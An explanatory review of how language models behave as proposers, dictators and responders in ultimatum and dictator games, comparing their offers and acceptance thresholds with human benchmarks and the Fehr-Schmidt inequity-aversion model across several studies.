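# Egalitarian splits by language models in ultimatum and dictator games

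## What are the two games, and how do people play them?

Economists and psychologists use the dictator game and the ultimatum game to study how people share money. In both, an experimenter gives one player a sum to divide with a stranger. In the dictator game, the first player, called the dictator, decides the split and the other player has no say. In the ultimatum game, the first player, called the proposer, suggests a split, and the second, called the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; if not, both get nothing. In both games, researchers focus on the offer, which is the share of the total that goes to the other player, usually given as a percentage.

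Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, using German marks. In the last few years, researchers have had large language models play the ultimatum and dictator games. Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and further training turns them into assistants such as ChatGPT. As proposers, they often offer something near half. Whether that is remarkable depends on how it compares with what a player who cared only for money would do and with what people do.

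### The self-interested benchmark

If two players are dividing 100 dollars in whole dollars, and each cares only about their own money and knows the same is true of the other, the games can be solved by backward induction. This standard method starts from the last decision and works back to the first. In the ultimatum game, the responder decides last. She gets nothing if she rejects, so she accepts any offer of at least 1 dollar. The proposer can foresee this, so he offers 1 dollar and keeps 99. In the dictator game, the other player cannot respond, so the dictator keeps all 100.

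If the proposer offers nothing, the responder gets zero whether she accepts or refuses, so self-interest does not settle her choice. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) points out that the game therefore has two solutions when money comes in smallest units. In one, the responder would refuse zero, so the proposer offers one unit. In the other, she would accept zero, so he offers nothing. When $100 is split in whole dollars, the two offers differ by one dollar. The self-interested benchmark here is the first solution.

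Game theorists call such a solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each player's plan must be the best one at every point where that player might have to move, including points the game never reaches. This rules out threats that a player would not carry out. If a responder threatened to refuse anything under 40 dollars and the proposer believed her, she would get 40. But a responder who cared only about money would accept even one dollar once it was offered, and a proposer who knew that would ignore the threat. The threat works only if something other than money, such as a dislike of bad deals or a promise she cannot break, would make her carry it out.

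### What people do

People play far from the benchmark. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Results varied a good deal between studies. The average offer was 26% among 21 participants in Peru, each with 160 dollars to divide, and 51% among 11 in Japan, with 50 dollars. Offers were somewhat lower when players had experience of the game or the sum was large. The effect of the sum was small, with average offers falling by less than six percentage points from the smallest sum in the collection to the largest, which was worth almost a fifth of a year's income per head.

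An average offer of 40% could come from many different distributions of offers. Most of the papers that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected did not report the distribution, but other reviews do. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) reports from the meta-analyses that the most common offer is half. Of the 875 offers in the studies that Fehr and Schmidt tabulated, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the total, and about 4% were below 20%. Offers of more than half, known as hyper-fair offers, hardly occurred.

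Proposers have some reason for this, because responders often reject offers below 20% of the total, according to the literature summary in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026). Some reject larger offers. In the 1982 experiment, one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4, or 30%. The overall rejection rate of 16% is a poor guide to how firm responders are, because it depends on what proposers offered. If every proposer offered half, even very demanding responders would reject nothing. A better measure is the minimum acceptable offer, the lowest share a responder will take. Some experimenters ask responders for this minimum before they see any offer, a procedure called the strategy method. Under this method, proposers offer slightly more and responders demand slightly more.

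For the dictator game, the usual reference is Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, *Dictator Games*. Dictators in it gave away 28% on average, and 36% of them gave nothing. The average again hides how much individual players differ. In a well-known 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about a fifth of dictators gave nothing, a fifth gave half and the rest fell in between. In another, by Andreoni and Miller, about 40% gave nothing and about 40% gave half. The average also depends on what else the rules let the dictator do. According to *Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, Zhang and Ortmann checked Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust except on one point. Dictators give markedly less when they are also allowed to take money from the other player, an effect that Engel had not found to be significant.

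### Does it matter how much money is at stake?

The median sum in the Oosterbeek collection is 10 dollars, and people might care less about fairness when splitting 10,000. Experimenters before 2011 had mostly found that responders kept rejecting low offers as the sums grew. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) suspected that those studies had too few low offers at high stakes to show an effect, since proposers who expect a rejection avoid making them. They recruited 916 participants in villages in north-eastern India, where wages were low enough for a research budget to cover very large stakes. They used four sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages, and worded the instructions to encourage low offers.

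As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share but a larger amount of money, and responders became less likely to reject an offer of any given percentage. At the top stake, according to a blog summary of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected one offer in 24. At the next-highest stake, about a month's income, they rejected more than a quarter of offers. Some participants had earned money in a task beforehand, 493 rupees on average, but this made no significant difference to how they played.

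The number of pairs at each stake was modest, and Polachek and colleagues repeat a warning from Larney and others that the pattern needs testing in larger samples before anyone treats it as general. Later studies of language models use the Indian offers as a human benchmark. But the instructions pushed proposers towards low offers, so the villagers offered smaller shares than people do in an ordinary ultimatum game, and a model that offers more than they did may still be offering what most people would.

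### Telling generosity from fear of rejection

A proposer in the ultimatum game who offers 40% may be kind, or may expect a 20% offer to be refused. That game alone cannot separate the two motives, so researchers also run the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. Whatever a dictator gives therefore comes from generosity, or at least from a wish to look decent to the experimenter. If the same person offers more when the other player can refuse, the extra is meant to avoid refusal.

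On the averages above, generosity accounts for about 28 of the 40 percentage points offered and fear of rejection for about 12. This split is rough because the two averages come from different collections of experiments with different participants. Comparing the games within one study, with the same wording and the same kind of player, works better, but the gap can still be ambiguous. A player who gives nothing as dictator and 40% as proposer shares only under threat. A player who gives the same amount in both games could be so committed to equal shares that the threat is irrelevant, or could equally have failed to notice that the rules differ. Giving more as dictator than as proposer is hard to explain by either generosity or fear of rejection, because the risk of refusal is no reason to cut an offer.

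Neither figure measures how the player would behave as a responder. Someone may give away half as a dictator and accept an offer of 5% as a responder, while another person may give nothing and refuse any offer under 40%.

### The Fehr-Schmidt model

Fehr and Schmidt gave each of these traits a number. They assumed that some people, besides wanting money, dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the one who is behind. For a player who receives x while the other receives y, they wrote the utility, the value the player puts on the outcome, as

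U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The first term is the player's own money. The second is a penalty that applies only when the other player has more, weighted by α (alpha), the envy parameter. The third is a penalty that applies only when the player has more, weighted by β (beta), the guilt parameter. Fehr and Schmidt required β to be at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α. They thought β = 1 was implausible because a person with that value would throw away a dollar to reduce a lead by a dollar. They set no upper limit on α. For a purely selfish player, α and β are both zero.

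Now let the total be 1 and let a responder face an offer s below one half. If she accepts, she has s and the proposer has 1 − s, so she is behind by 1 − 2s, and her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If she rejects, both have nothing. There is no money and no inequality, and her utility is zero. She therefore accepts only if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

The right-hand side is her minimum acceptable offer. With α = 0.5 it is 0.5/2, or 25%. If she is offered 25 dollars out of 100, she is 50 behind, and half of 50 is 25, so the envy exactly cancels the money. At 20 dollars she is 60 behind and her utility is 20 − 30 = −10, so she rejects the offer. Even modest envy, with α = 1/3, is enough for her to refuse anything under 20%. With α = 1 the threshold is 1/3. Extreme envy adds little, since the threshold approaches one half as α grows but never passes it. She always accepts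 offers of half or more, because guilt, with β below 1, can never cancel the whole gain.

The dictator's problem turns on the other parameter. If he gives s, up to one half, he keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so his utility is (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s), or

U = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Each dollar the dictator gives away costs him one dollar and narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2β to him. He therefore gives half if β is above 1/2, gives nothing if it is below, and is indifferent between giving and keeping at exactly 1/2. He never gives more than half, because he would then be giving up money to end up with less than the other player, so no permitted values of α and β produce a hyper-fair offer.

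Contrary to the prediction, most dictators in the 1994 experiment gave something between nothing and half, and Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data refute the simple version of their model. They fix this by letting guilt grow more than proportionally with the size of the advantage. The first dollars given away then relieve more guilt than later ones, so a dictator may stop before reaching an equal split.

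In an ultimatum game, a proposer whose β (dislike of getting more than the other player) is above 1/2 offers half to any responder. A proposer with a smaller β wants to offer the least the responder will accept. That minimum depends on the responder's α (dislike of getting less than the other player), which the proposer usually does not know. Fehr and Schmidt chose a population of responders to fit the ultimatum data: 30% have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. The smallest shares these groups accept are 0, 25%, 33% and 44%, respectively.

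| Offer (dollars) | Responders who accept | Proposer keeps if accepted | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99 | 29.70 |
| 25 | 60% | 75 | 45.00 |
| 33.33 | 90% | 66.67 | 60.00 |
| 44.44 | 100% | 55.56 | 55.56 |

A proposer who feels no guilt does best by offering a third of the money. One with mild guilt, β = 0.25, does best at 44%. Both would give nothing as dictators. So a proposer with almost no generosity may still offer more than 40% if he believes some responders will refuse less. The theory's fit to ultimatum offers isn't independent support for it, because its parameters were chosen to match those offers. The same parameters were then tested on other games, such as markets and contributions to a common fund, and did reasonably well.

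### How a language model takes part

To have a language model play, a researcher writes a prompt that states the rules, the sum and the model's role, and asks for a decision. Araujo and Uhlig told the model that it had an amount to distribute between itself and either a person or another AI model, explained what a refusal would mean, and asked how much it proposed and why. In other versions, the model advised a human who was making the offer. The model had to answer in a fixed format, with one figure to keep and one to hand over, and Araujo and Uhlig discarded answers whose figures did not add up to the total. Polachek and colleagues reused the instructions from the Indian villages and asked for only a number. They changed as little as possible for the dictator game, mainly calling the second player a receiver instead of a responder.

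Researchers give a model the same prompt many times because its output varies from run to run. A model writes by repeatedly picking a word or word fragment from a list of candidates with probabilities attached, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. At a low temperature nearly every run gives the same reply, and at a higher one the replies vary more. Araujo and Uhlig ran the same prompt 50 times and Polachek and colleagues 150 times, each time in a fresh session so that no run could draw on an earlier one. The runs are statistically independent, but 150 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 150 people. The spread of offers among villagers reflects differences between people, while the spread in a model's offers reflects the temperature and how strongly the prompt favours one answer. A small change of wording may shift all 150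 replies together.

The money is usually only a number in the prompt, so Polachek and colleagues could add a stake of 200,000 rupees to the original four at no cost. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded human studies without real payments from their meta-analysis, the source of the 40% benchmark, because those studies record what people do in a hypothetical situation. The same rule would exclude nearly every experiment on language models.

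## How much do language models offer?

As proposers in the ultimatum game, language models have made average offers ranging from 2% to 68% of the money. As dictators, they have given between nothing and about half. Offers of 40% to 50% are common, especially when the prompt does not push the model towards a low figure. But any one model's offers depend heavily on the wording, the sum and the identity of the other player.

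### The early dictator experiments

Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, had four OpenAI models play dictator games in December 2022. They knew of no earlier test of altruism in an AI system. They tried to make the stakes real by promising in the prompt to buy between 10 and 1,000 tokens, the units in which OpenAI charges for its models, to use the model that was playing. The model could pass part of that purchase to another OpenAI model, the experimenter or a charity. Such a purchase has no obvious value to a program that predicts text, so the models may have treated the stakes like any other number in a prompt.

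Before the games, the researchers checked whether each model would take the most tokens when nobody else was affected. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, did so in 92% of its decisions. The three smaller models did so in 16% to 19%, and one of them, text-ada-001, gave unusable answers 63% of the time. In the dictator game, the median gift from text-davinci-003 was 30%, while the smaller models gave 1% or less, often a single token. These small gifts aren't good evidence of selfishness, because the smaller models also usually failed to take the most tokens when they played alone.

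The gifts from text-davinci-003 were distributed much like human ones, mostly between nothing and half, with peaks at both ends. It gave 32% to 36% to other models but only 22% to 24% to the experimenter or the charity. Two other early studies used OpenAI's chat models. Brookins and DeBacker tested GPT-3.5 in the dictator game in 2023, and in 2024 Mei and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with records of tens of thousands of human players.

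Most later models return a usable number nearly every time, so researchers no longer need to ask whether a low gift is a garbled answer. The most capable model Johnson and Obradovich tested was also the most generous, but that pattern has not lasted. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that can follow the rules far better than anything OpenAI offered in 2022, gives almost nothing as the dictator.

### Ten models in both games

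That result comes from Polachek and colleagues, who ran ten models from five companies between February 2025 and January 2026. Each model played both games at five stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. In half of the runs, the prompt told the model that it already had 493 rupees, and in the other half that it had none. The researchers ran each combination of game, stake and prompt 150 times, which gave 3,000 answers per model, apart from a few they could not use.

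Each of their prompts began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. The instructions from the Indian experiment then included an argument that a proposer should offer the minimum to leave with as much money as possible, and the dictator prompt included a shorter version of that argument. These averages therefore come from prompts that pushed the models somewhat toward low offers.

The table gives averages over the four stakes that the Indian villagers also played. The dictator column is calculated from the paper's figures for each stake. The last column shows the lowest and highest average offer at any single stake, including 200,000 rupees. In the paper's appendix, the identifiers for the models it calls GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 are those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so those two labels may be wrong.

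| Player | Gives as dictator | Offers as proposer | Range of proposer averages across stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% | 42–50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% | 34–45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% | 30–40% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% | 28–37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% | 9–39% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% | 17–32% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% | 8–37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% | 0–19% |
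| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 2–6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% | 0–6% |
| Indian villagers | not tested | 19% | 12–24% |

In the dictator game, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to an even split on average. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 answers at each of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly a fifth in all 300 answers at 2,000. A person who cared about equal shares would have no reason to split 200 and 200,000 rupees equally but not 2,000.

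GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o offered more than the villagers at every stake, but only GPT-5.1 offered more than the 40% that people offer in ordinary ultimatum games.

In Polachek and colleagues' tables, Kimi K1.5 offered an average of 6%, compared with the villagers' 19%. It offered 5% at 20 rupees, 19% at 2,000, and less than 1% at each of the other three stakes. One passage in the paper contradicts the tables by also listing Kimi among the models that offer more than the villagers.

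#### Do the models react to the threat of rejection?

Five models offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The only exception was GPT-3.5 at 200,000 rupees. The threat of refusal raised offers by 13 to 16 percentage points in four of the five, close to the difference of about 12 points between human averages in the two games. The threat raised DeepSeek-R1's offers by only 4 points because the model's most common offer as proposer was one rupee, though it sometimes offered much more.

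The other five models gave more in the dictator game than they offered in the ultimatum game. The difference was only two percentage points for Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4 gave 49% in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, and offered 23% in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to tell the two games apart.

The wording of the prompts is another possible explanation. The ultimatum prompt spends a paragraph arguing that a responder who wants money will accept any positive offer, while the dictator prompt has only two sentences on why giving little is profitable. This argument could lead a model to cut its offer in the ultimatum game even if it can apply the rules correctly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every version of the prompts includes the argument.

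#### Stakes, wealth and one repeated sentence

The villagers' average offer fell steadily as the stake grew, from 24% at 20 rupees to 12% at 20,000. Of the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro also lowered its offers steadily, starting from 6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 9% at 20 rupees, 39% at 200 and at 2,000, and 10% at 200,000. Opus 4.1 offered 37% at 200 rupees and 8% at 2,000. In a regression on all the ultimatum answers, a tenfold rise in the stake lowered the villagers' offers by nearly 5 percentage points, and those of the three models that responded most like them by about 2.

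Telling the model that it already had 493 rupees also affected its offers, although the villagers' earnings had not significantly affected their play. It lowered the estimated offers of GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 by about 15 points and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o by about 9, whereas one might expect a richer player to give more, if anything. The other six models' estimated offers changed by 4 points or less.

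Polachek and colleagues also ran a second version of the ultimatum prompt. The original opened with a request to respond as if human, and the second version differed only in repeating that request just before the final instruction. By the regression estimates, the repetition raised Kimi's offers by 30 points, Opus 4.1's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15. Sonnet 4.5's offers fell by 7 points, and it offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers. GPT-5.1's offers did not change.

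Repeating a sentence in the prompt doesn't change the game's rules or payoffs. If it can move a model's average offer by 30 points, then Kimi's 6% reflects the particular prompt at least as much as the model.

### Six models and larger sums

Araujo and Uhlig used short prompts that gave no argument for low offers. They tested each of the six models in 16 settings, combining four sums ($10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000), two roles for the model (player or adviser) and two kinds of opponent (human or AI).

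Five of the six models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the researchers ran them on an ordinary laptop. The sixth, GPT-5 mini, ran on its developer's servers. The table shows each model's size in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), its average offer, and two regression estimates of how the offer depends on the sum.

| Model | Parameters | Average offer | Estimated offer at $10 | Change per tenfold rise in the sum |
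|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 68% | 83% | −13 points |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 62% | 70% | −5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 44% | 57% | −9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 32 billion | 33% | 41% | −5 points |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 23% | 15% | +6 points |
| GPT-5 mini | not public | 7.5% | 7% | no significant change |

The share offered fell as the sum grew in four of the six models, as it does with people. In three of those four, the sum explained only 5% to 9% of the variation. In the fourth, the small Llama, the estimated offer dropped from 83% at 10 dollars to about 44% at 10,000. The players' identities usually mattered more than the sum. The DeepSeek model offered about 27 percentage points more to a person than to another AI, while Gemma offered about 24 points less to a person.

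The large Llama's 44% average combines very different offers. The model offered around 90% when it played for itself and suggested about 20% when it advised a human. Averaging such settings can produce a figure near half even if the model almost never proposes an equal split.

Araujo and Uhlig also discarded malformed answers, another reason for caution. They first ran each setting 100 times and later settled on 50. They kept 1,600 answers from Gemma, the full number for 100 runs of 16 settings, but only 1,200 from the small Llama, which suggests that about a quarter of its replies were malformed. If most of those came from a few settings, the model's average gives more weight to the others.

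GPT-5 mini offered the least of the six models, and its offers were low at every sum. Its written explanations often followed the textbook solution, in which a rational responder accepts anything above zero. GPT-5.1, from the same family, offered more than any other model in the rupee experiment, even though that prompt argued for low offers. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since only one asked for a human answer, but the two models also differ in size.

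### Offers of more than half

Some models regularly make hyper-fair offers, which people rarely make. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the small Llama and Mistral offered more than 60% on average across all settings, and the large Llama offered around 90% when it played for itself. In one case, Mistral advised a human to keep $1 of $10 and give the other $9 to an AI model.

Offering more than half makes little sense as protection against refusal, since even the most envious responder in the Fehr-Schmidt model accepts half. Guilt cannot explain such offers either. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training has made some models too accommodating, but testing this would require evidence from training itself.

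Not all small models offer more than half, and there is little evidence that the larger commercial models do. In the rupee experiment, no model's average offer exceeded half at any stake in either game. The clearest cases are open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model stopped making these offers when it advised a human.

### Peaks at 40 and 50

An average can also hide the fact that a model makes nearly the same offer every time. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) asked three commercial models to divide 100 coins worth 10 cents each, using the instructions from an earlier experiment with people, and ran each model 1,000 times. GPT-4o's offers centred on about 40 coins, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's peaked at 50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 40 almost every time. The temperature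 was set to zero, so narrow peaks are expected, and 1,000 runs add little information beyond what a handful would give.

The same version of GPT-4o averaged 34% in the rupee experiment. The rupee prompt argued for the minimum offer and this one did not, yet GPT-4o's average offers differ by only about 6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's are also close, at 38% and 40%, though the two experiments used different versions of it. So these two models' offers seem to change fairly little with different instructions, unlike Kimi's.

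Models make different offers when they are given a character to play. Kitadai and colleagues gave each of the 1,000 copies the measured traits of a real American survey participant, such as altruism and dislike of inequality. GPT-4o's and Gemini's most common offer then rose to 50 coins, while Claude's offers spread out below 50. The distribution of offers was still some way from the human one.

The fullest comparison of open-weight models is *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026). Bin Tareaf ran twelve models, mostly small and several old, on a single graphics card. Each played 300 one-shot ultimatum games over 100 points, except one that completed 150.

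Seven of the models offered between 47% and 51% on average. One offered 40%, one 60% and three about 20%. Their offers barely changed from one set of 50 games to the next, with a standard deviation of 5 points at most and often zero.

Model size does not explain the differences in offers. Four of the twelve models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Those with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters all offered about half, while the one with 8 billion offered 22%. Apart from that model, the two lowest offers came from a Gemma model and a small reasoning model, the only one in the set according to Bin Tareaf.

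He also tested whether each model's average offer was within 5 points of the human average. Only the model that offered 40% passed in the ultimatum game, and none passed in the dictator game, where people give 28%. Seven models failed because they offer almost exactly half, which makes them too fair, or at least too uniform, to stand in for people.

### Models released in 2026

Most of these results are for models that their developers have since replaced. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks from behavioural science. For the dictator and ultimatum games, they told the model that it was a player in an economics game and asked how it would divide 100 dollars. They compared 200 answers per game with the choices of human players on the teaching platform MobLab.

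The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of dollars by which a model's answers would have to shift to match the human distribution. In the dictator game, all nine commercial models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored exactly 25.8. Nine models would be unlikely to get the same score to one decimal place unless they all gave the same amount every time.

We can't tell what that amount was from the distance alone. If a model always gives nothing, its distance equals the average human gift, which is 28 dollars if MobLab's players behave like those in Engel's meta-study. If it always gives half, the distance is about 22 dollars, because few people give more than half. The score of 25.8 lies between the two, so the amount could be either. Half seems more likely, since GPT-4.1 is among the nine and the earlier GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave close to half as dictators even when the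 prompt included arguments against it. But DeepSeek-R1 shows that a reasoning model might give nothing.

The same nine models differ more as proposers, with distances from 8.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 16.5 for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5 scored 13.7. These scores are closer to human play than the dictator scores, but they can't be converted into average offers either, because a model can differ from the human distribution by offering too much, too little or too uniformly.

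These models' answers are generally too uniform. Averaged over nine tasks, the answers of the leading general-purpose models varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's did. Huang and colleagues found that Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on records from psychology experiments, came much closer, at 93%.

### How common is a near-even offer?

Most human offers lie between 40% and 50%. The table shows how many models offered between 40% and 51% as proposers, with the upper limit raised by one point to include a Mistral model. It uses each model's average offer, except for Kitadai and colleagues, where it uses the most common offer.

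| Study | Below 40% | 40–51% | Above 51% | What the prompt asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polachek and colleagues | 9 | 1 | 0 | To answer as a human, with an argument for offering the minimum |
| Araujo and Uhlig | 3 | 1 | 2 | To propose a split and explain it |
| Kitadai and colleagues | 0 | 3 | 0 | To divide coins, with instructions from a human experiment |
| Bin Tareaf | 3 | 8 | 1 | To divide points under neutral rules |

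Thirteen of the 31 entries are near-even, 15 are lower and 3 are higher. A few models appear twice. One of the near-even entries is the large Llama, whose 44% is the average of two extremes. Nine of the 15 low entries come from the one study whose prompt included an argument for low offers. Without that study, 12 of 21 entries are near-even.

This count is rough because it gives a 3-billion-parameter model the same weight as a commercial one and mixes different sums and opponents. It supports calling near-even offers common under neutral prompts, but not treating them as a property of language models in general, since a third of the models in Bin Tareaf's experiment and most of those in Araujo and Uhlig's did something else without any pressure from the prompt.

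## Do language models turn down low offers?

Most language models tested as responders accept low offers that many people refuse. Several of them give away about half when they divide the money themselves, so their offers alone don't show what they will accept.

### Two ways of finding a threshold

One method is to make the model a specific offer, such as 2 dollars out of 10, and ask it to accept or reject. Researchers repeat this many times for each size of offer and usually take the threshold to be the smallest offer that the model accepts more than half the time. In the other method, called the strategy method, the model states in advance the smallest offer it would accept.

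The accept-or-reject method can measure a model's threshold only to within the gap between offers. If offers come in whole dollars, a model that would take one cent looks the same as one that needs 90 cents. But the method can reveal inconsistent play, such as accepting 3 dollars and refusing 6. Asking the model to state a minimum gives a more precise threshold, but it can't reveal that kind of inconsistency, and the model never has to turn down an actual offer. None of the studies below used both methods on the same model, so it is unclear whether models, like people, demand slightly more when they state a minimum.

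For a human yardstick, the population that Fehr and Schmidt chose to fit the ultimatum data has an average minimum acceptable offer of 22%.

### Predicting other people's refusals

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, ran the earliest of these experiments, on five OpenAI models older than ChatGPT. Their prompt described a scene in the third person instead of asking the model what it would accept. In one version, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4, and the text breaks off just as Ms. Huang decides. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to "accept" and "reject" as the next word, for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, with 10,000 pairs of names.

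The largest model's acceptance rates closely followed those of human responders. It predicted that people would almost always accept offers of half or more and would rarely accept $0 or $1. The smaller models gave roughly the same acceptance rate whatever the offer, so their answers are not evidence about fairness.

The largest model's predictions also depended heavily on gender. On average, it predicted a 20% chance that a woman would accept 2 dollars from a man, and a 60% chance that a man would accept 2 dollars from a woman. Human experiments have repeatedly found gender differences in this game, but the pattern varies between studies, and the model's gap may come partly from stereotypes in its training text.

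Aher and colleagues knew that the models' training data probably described the classic experiments, so they wrote new variants of the other three experiments in their study, but not of the ultimatum game. The largest model may therefore have been repeating published acceptance rates. In any case, a model can predict that Ms. Huang will refuse 1 dollar and still accept the same offer itself.

### Estimates of envy and guilt

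Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, made offers directly to language models. They told the model that it was playing against someone with, for example, 10 dollars, and asked it to work out what each player would receive, accept or reject the offer, and give a reason. They asked each question 100 times. They tested nine models and analysed only the six that could reliably do the arithmetic.

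They then turned each model's behaviour into the two parameters of the Fehr-Schmidt model. For a pool of P dollars and a switching point s, the smallest offer the model usually accepts, they calculated envy as

α = s / (P − 2s)

The envy parameter α can be calculated from a responder's minimum acceptable offer. Five of the six models had a lower α than people, meaning that they accepted lower offers. The sixth, Llama 2 13B, rejected every offer. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, even a very envious responder accepts half or more, so these rejections probably reflect a failure to play the game rather than a strong taste for equality.

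Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model from Google. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. Its envy parameter was 0.454, below the range of 0.6 to 1.0 that they give for people, and its guilt parameter was 0.542, above the human range of 0.2 to 0.3. Gemma's guilt parameter was therefore higher than its envy parameter, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody's guilt exceeds their envy. Telling Gemma that it was a man or a woman changed its play only slightly.

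#### Problems with the two numbers

The guilt estimates are not reliable because Ross and colleagues calculated the guilt parameter, β, as 1 minus the average share the model offered. A larger offer therefore produces a smaller β, and a proposer who kept everything would get a β of 1, the highest possible guilt. Gemma's estimate of 0.542 corresponds to an offer of about 46% under the same formula, which fits the 46% to 48% it offered in the versions with a gender. The table applies the formula to the average offers in both studies and to the human average of 40% from the Oosterbeek meta-analysis.

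| Proposer | Average offer | Guilt by this formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |
| Gemma-7B | 46% | 0.54 |
| People | 40% | 0.60 |

By this measure, people show more guilt than any of the models. The models seem to exceed the human level only because the comparison uses human figures that Fehr and Schmidt obtained by a different method. An ultimatum offer is also a poor measure of guilt because the proposer may fear refusal. The offers do support the simpler claim that all seven models offered more than people do on average.

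The envy estimate for Gemma has a different problem, which probably makes it too high. Corazzini and colleagues used pools of 2 to 10 units and allowed only whole units. One unit is 10% of a pool of 10 but 25% of a pool of 4, so a responder with no envy who accepts an offer of one unit from a pool of 4 would still score α = 1/(4 − 2) = 0.5. Much of Gemma's 0.454 probably comes from these coarse steps, which would put its real envy further below the human range than the estimate suggests.

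### Stated minimums

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models for the lowest amount they would accept out of 100 dollars, which gives a finer measure than whole-dollar offers from a small pool. They collected 100 valid answers from each model and compared them with the human records that Mei and colleagues had used. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B would accept significantly less than people, but DeepSeek-V3 would not.

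In the ultimatum game, GPT-4o set its minimum acceptable offer at 1 dollar in all 100 runs, nearly the lowest the rules allow. As dictator, it gave away exactly 50 dollars, an equal split, every time, whereas human answers vary in both games.

Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of Turing test. They drew one answer from the model and one from the human records and checked which was more likely under the human distribution. GPT-4o passed as a responder, although it always gave a minimum of 1 dollar. It could pass only if that answer is common among people too. Some people in the human records insisted on much more, which GPT-4o never did.

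The researchers gave the models 14 characters to play, varying gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. These characters significantly changed the responder's minimum in 52% of the tests, more than in any other game the researchers tried, compared with 12.5% in the public goods game, where players contribute to a common fund. GPT-4o's 1-dollar minimum is therefore its default answer, and a model playing a particular role may demand more or less. The answer format also matters. When the researchers offered multiple-choice answers in steps of 5 dollars, the models could not choose a minimum of 1 dollar.

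#### Six models with different thresholds

Araujo and Uhlig also asked their six models for the lowest share they would accept, using the same sums and pairings of people and AIs as before. The last column of the table is a regression estimate of how much the minimum changes when the model gives advice, holding the sum and the type of proposer fixed.

| Model | Average offer as proposer | Average minimum as responder | Change in minimum when advising a person |
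|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 46.7% | −3.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 68% | 36.3% | +29.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 33% | 16.5% | −11.4 points |
| Gemma 3 | 23% | 11.8% | −1.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 44% | 10.0% | −9.8 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | −0.4 points |

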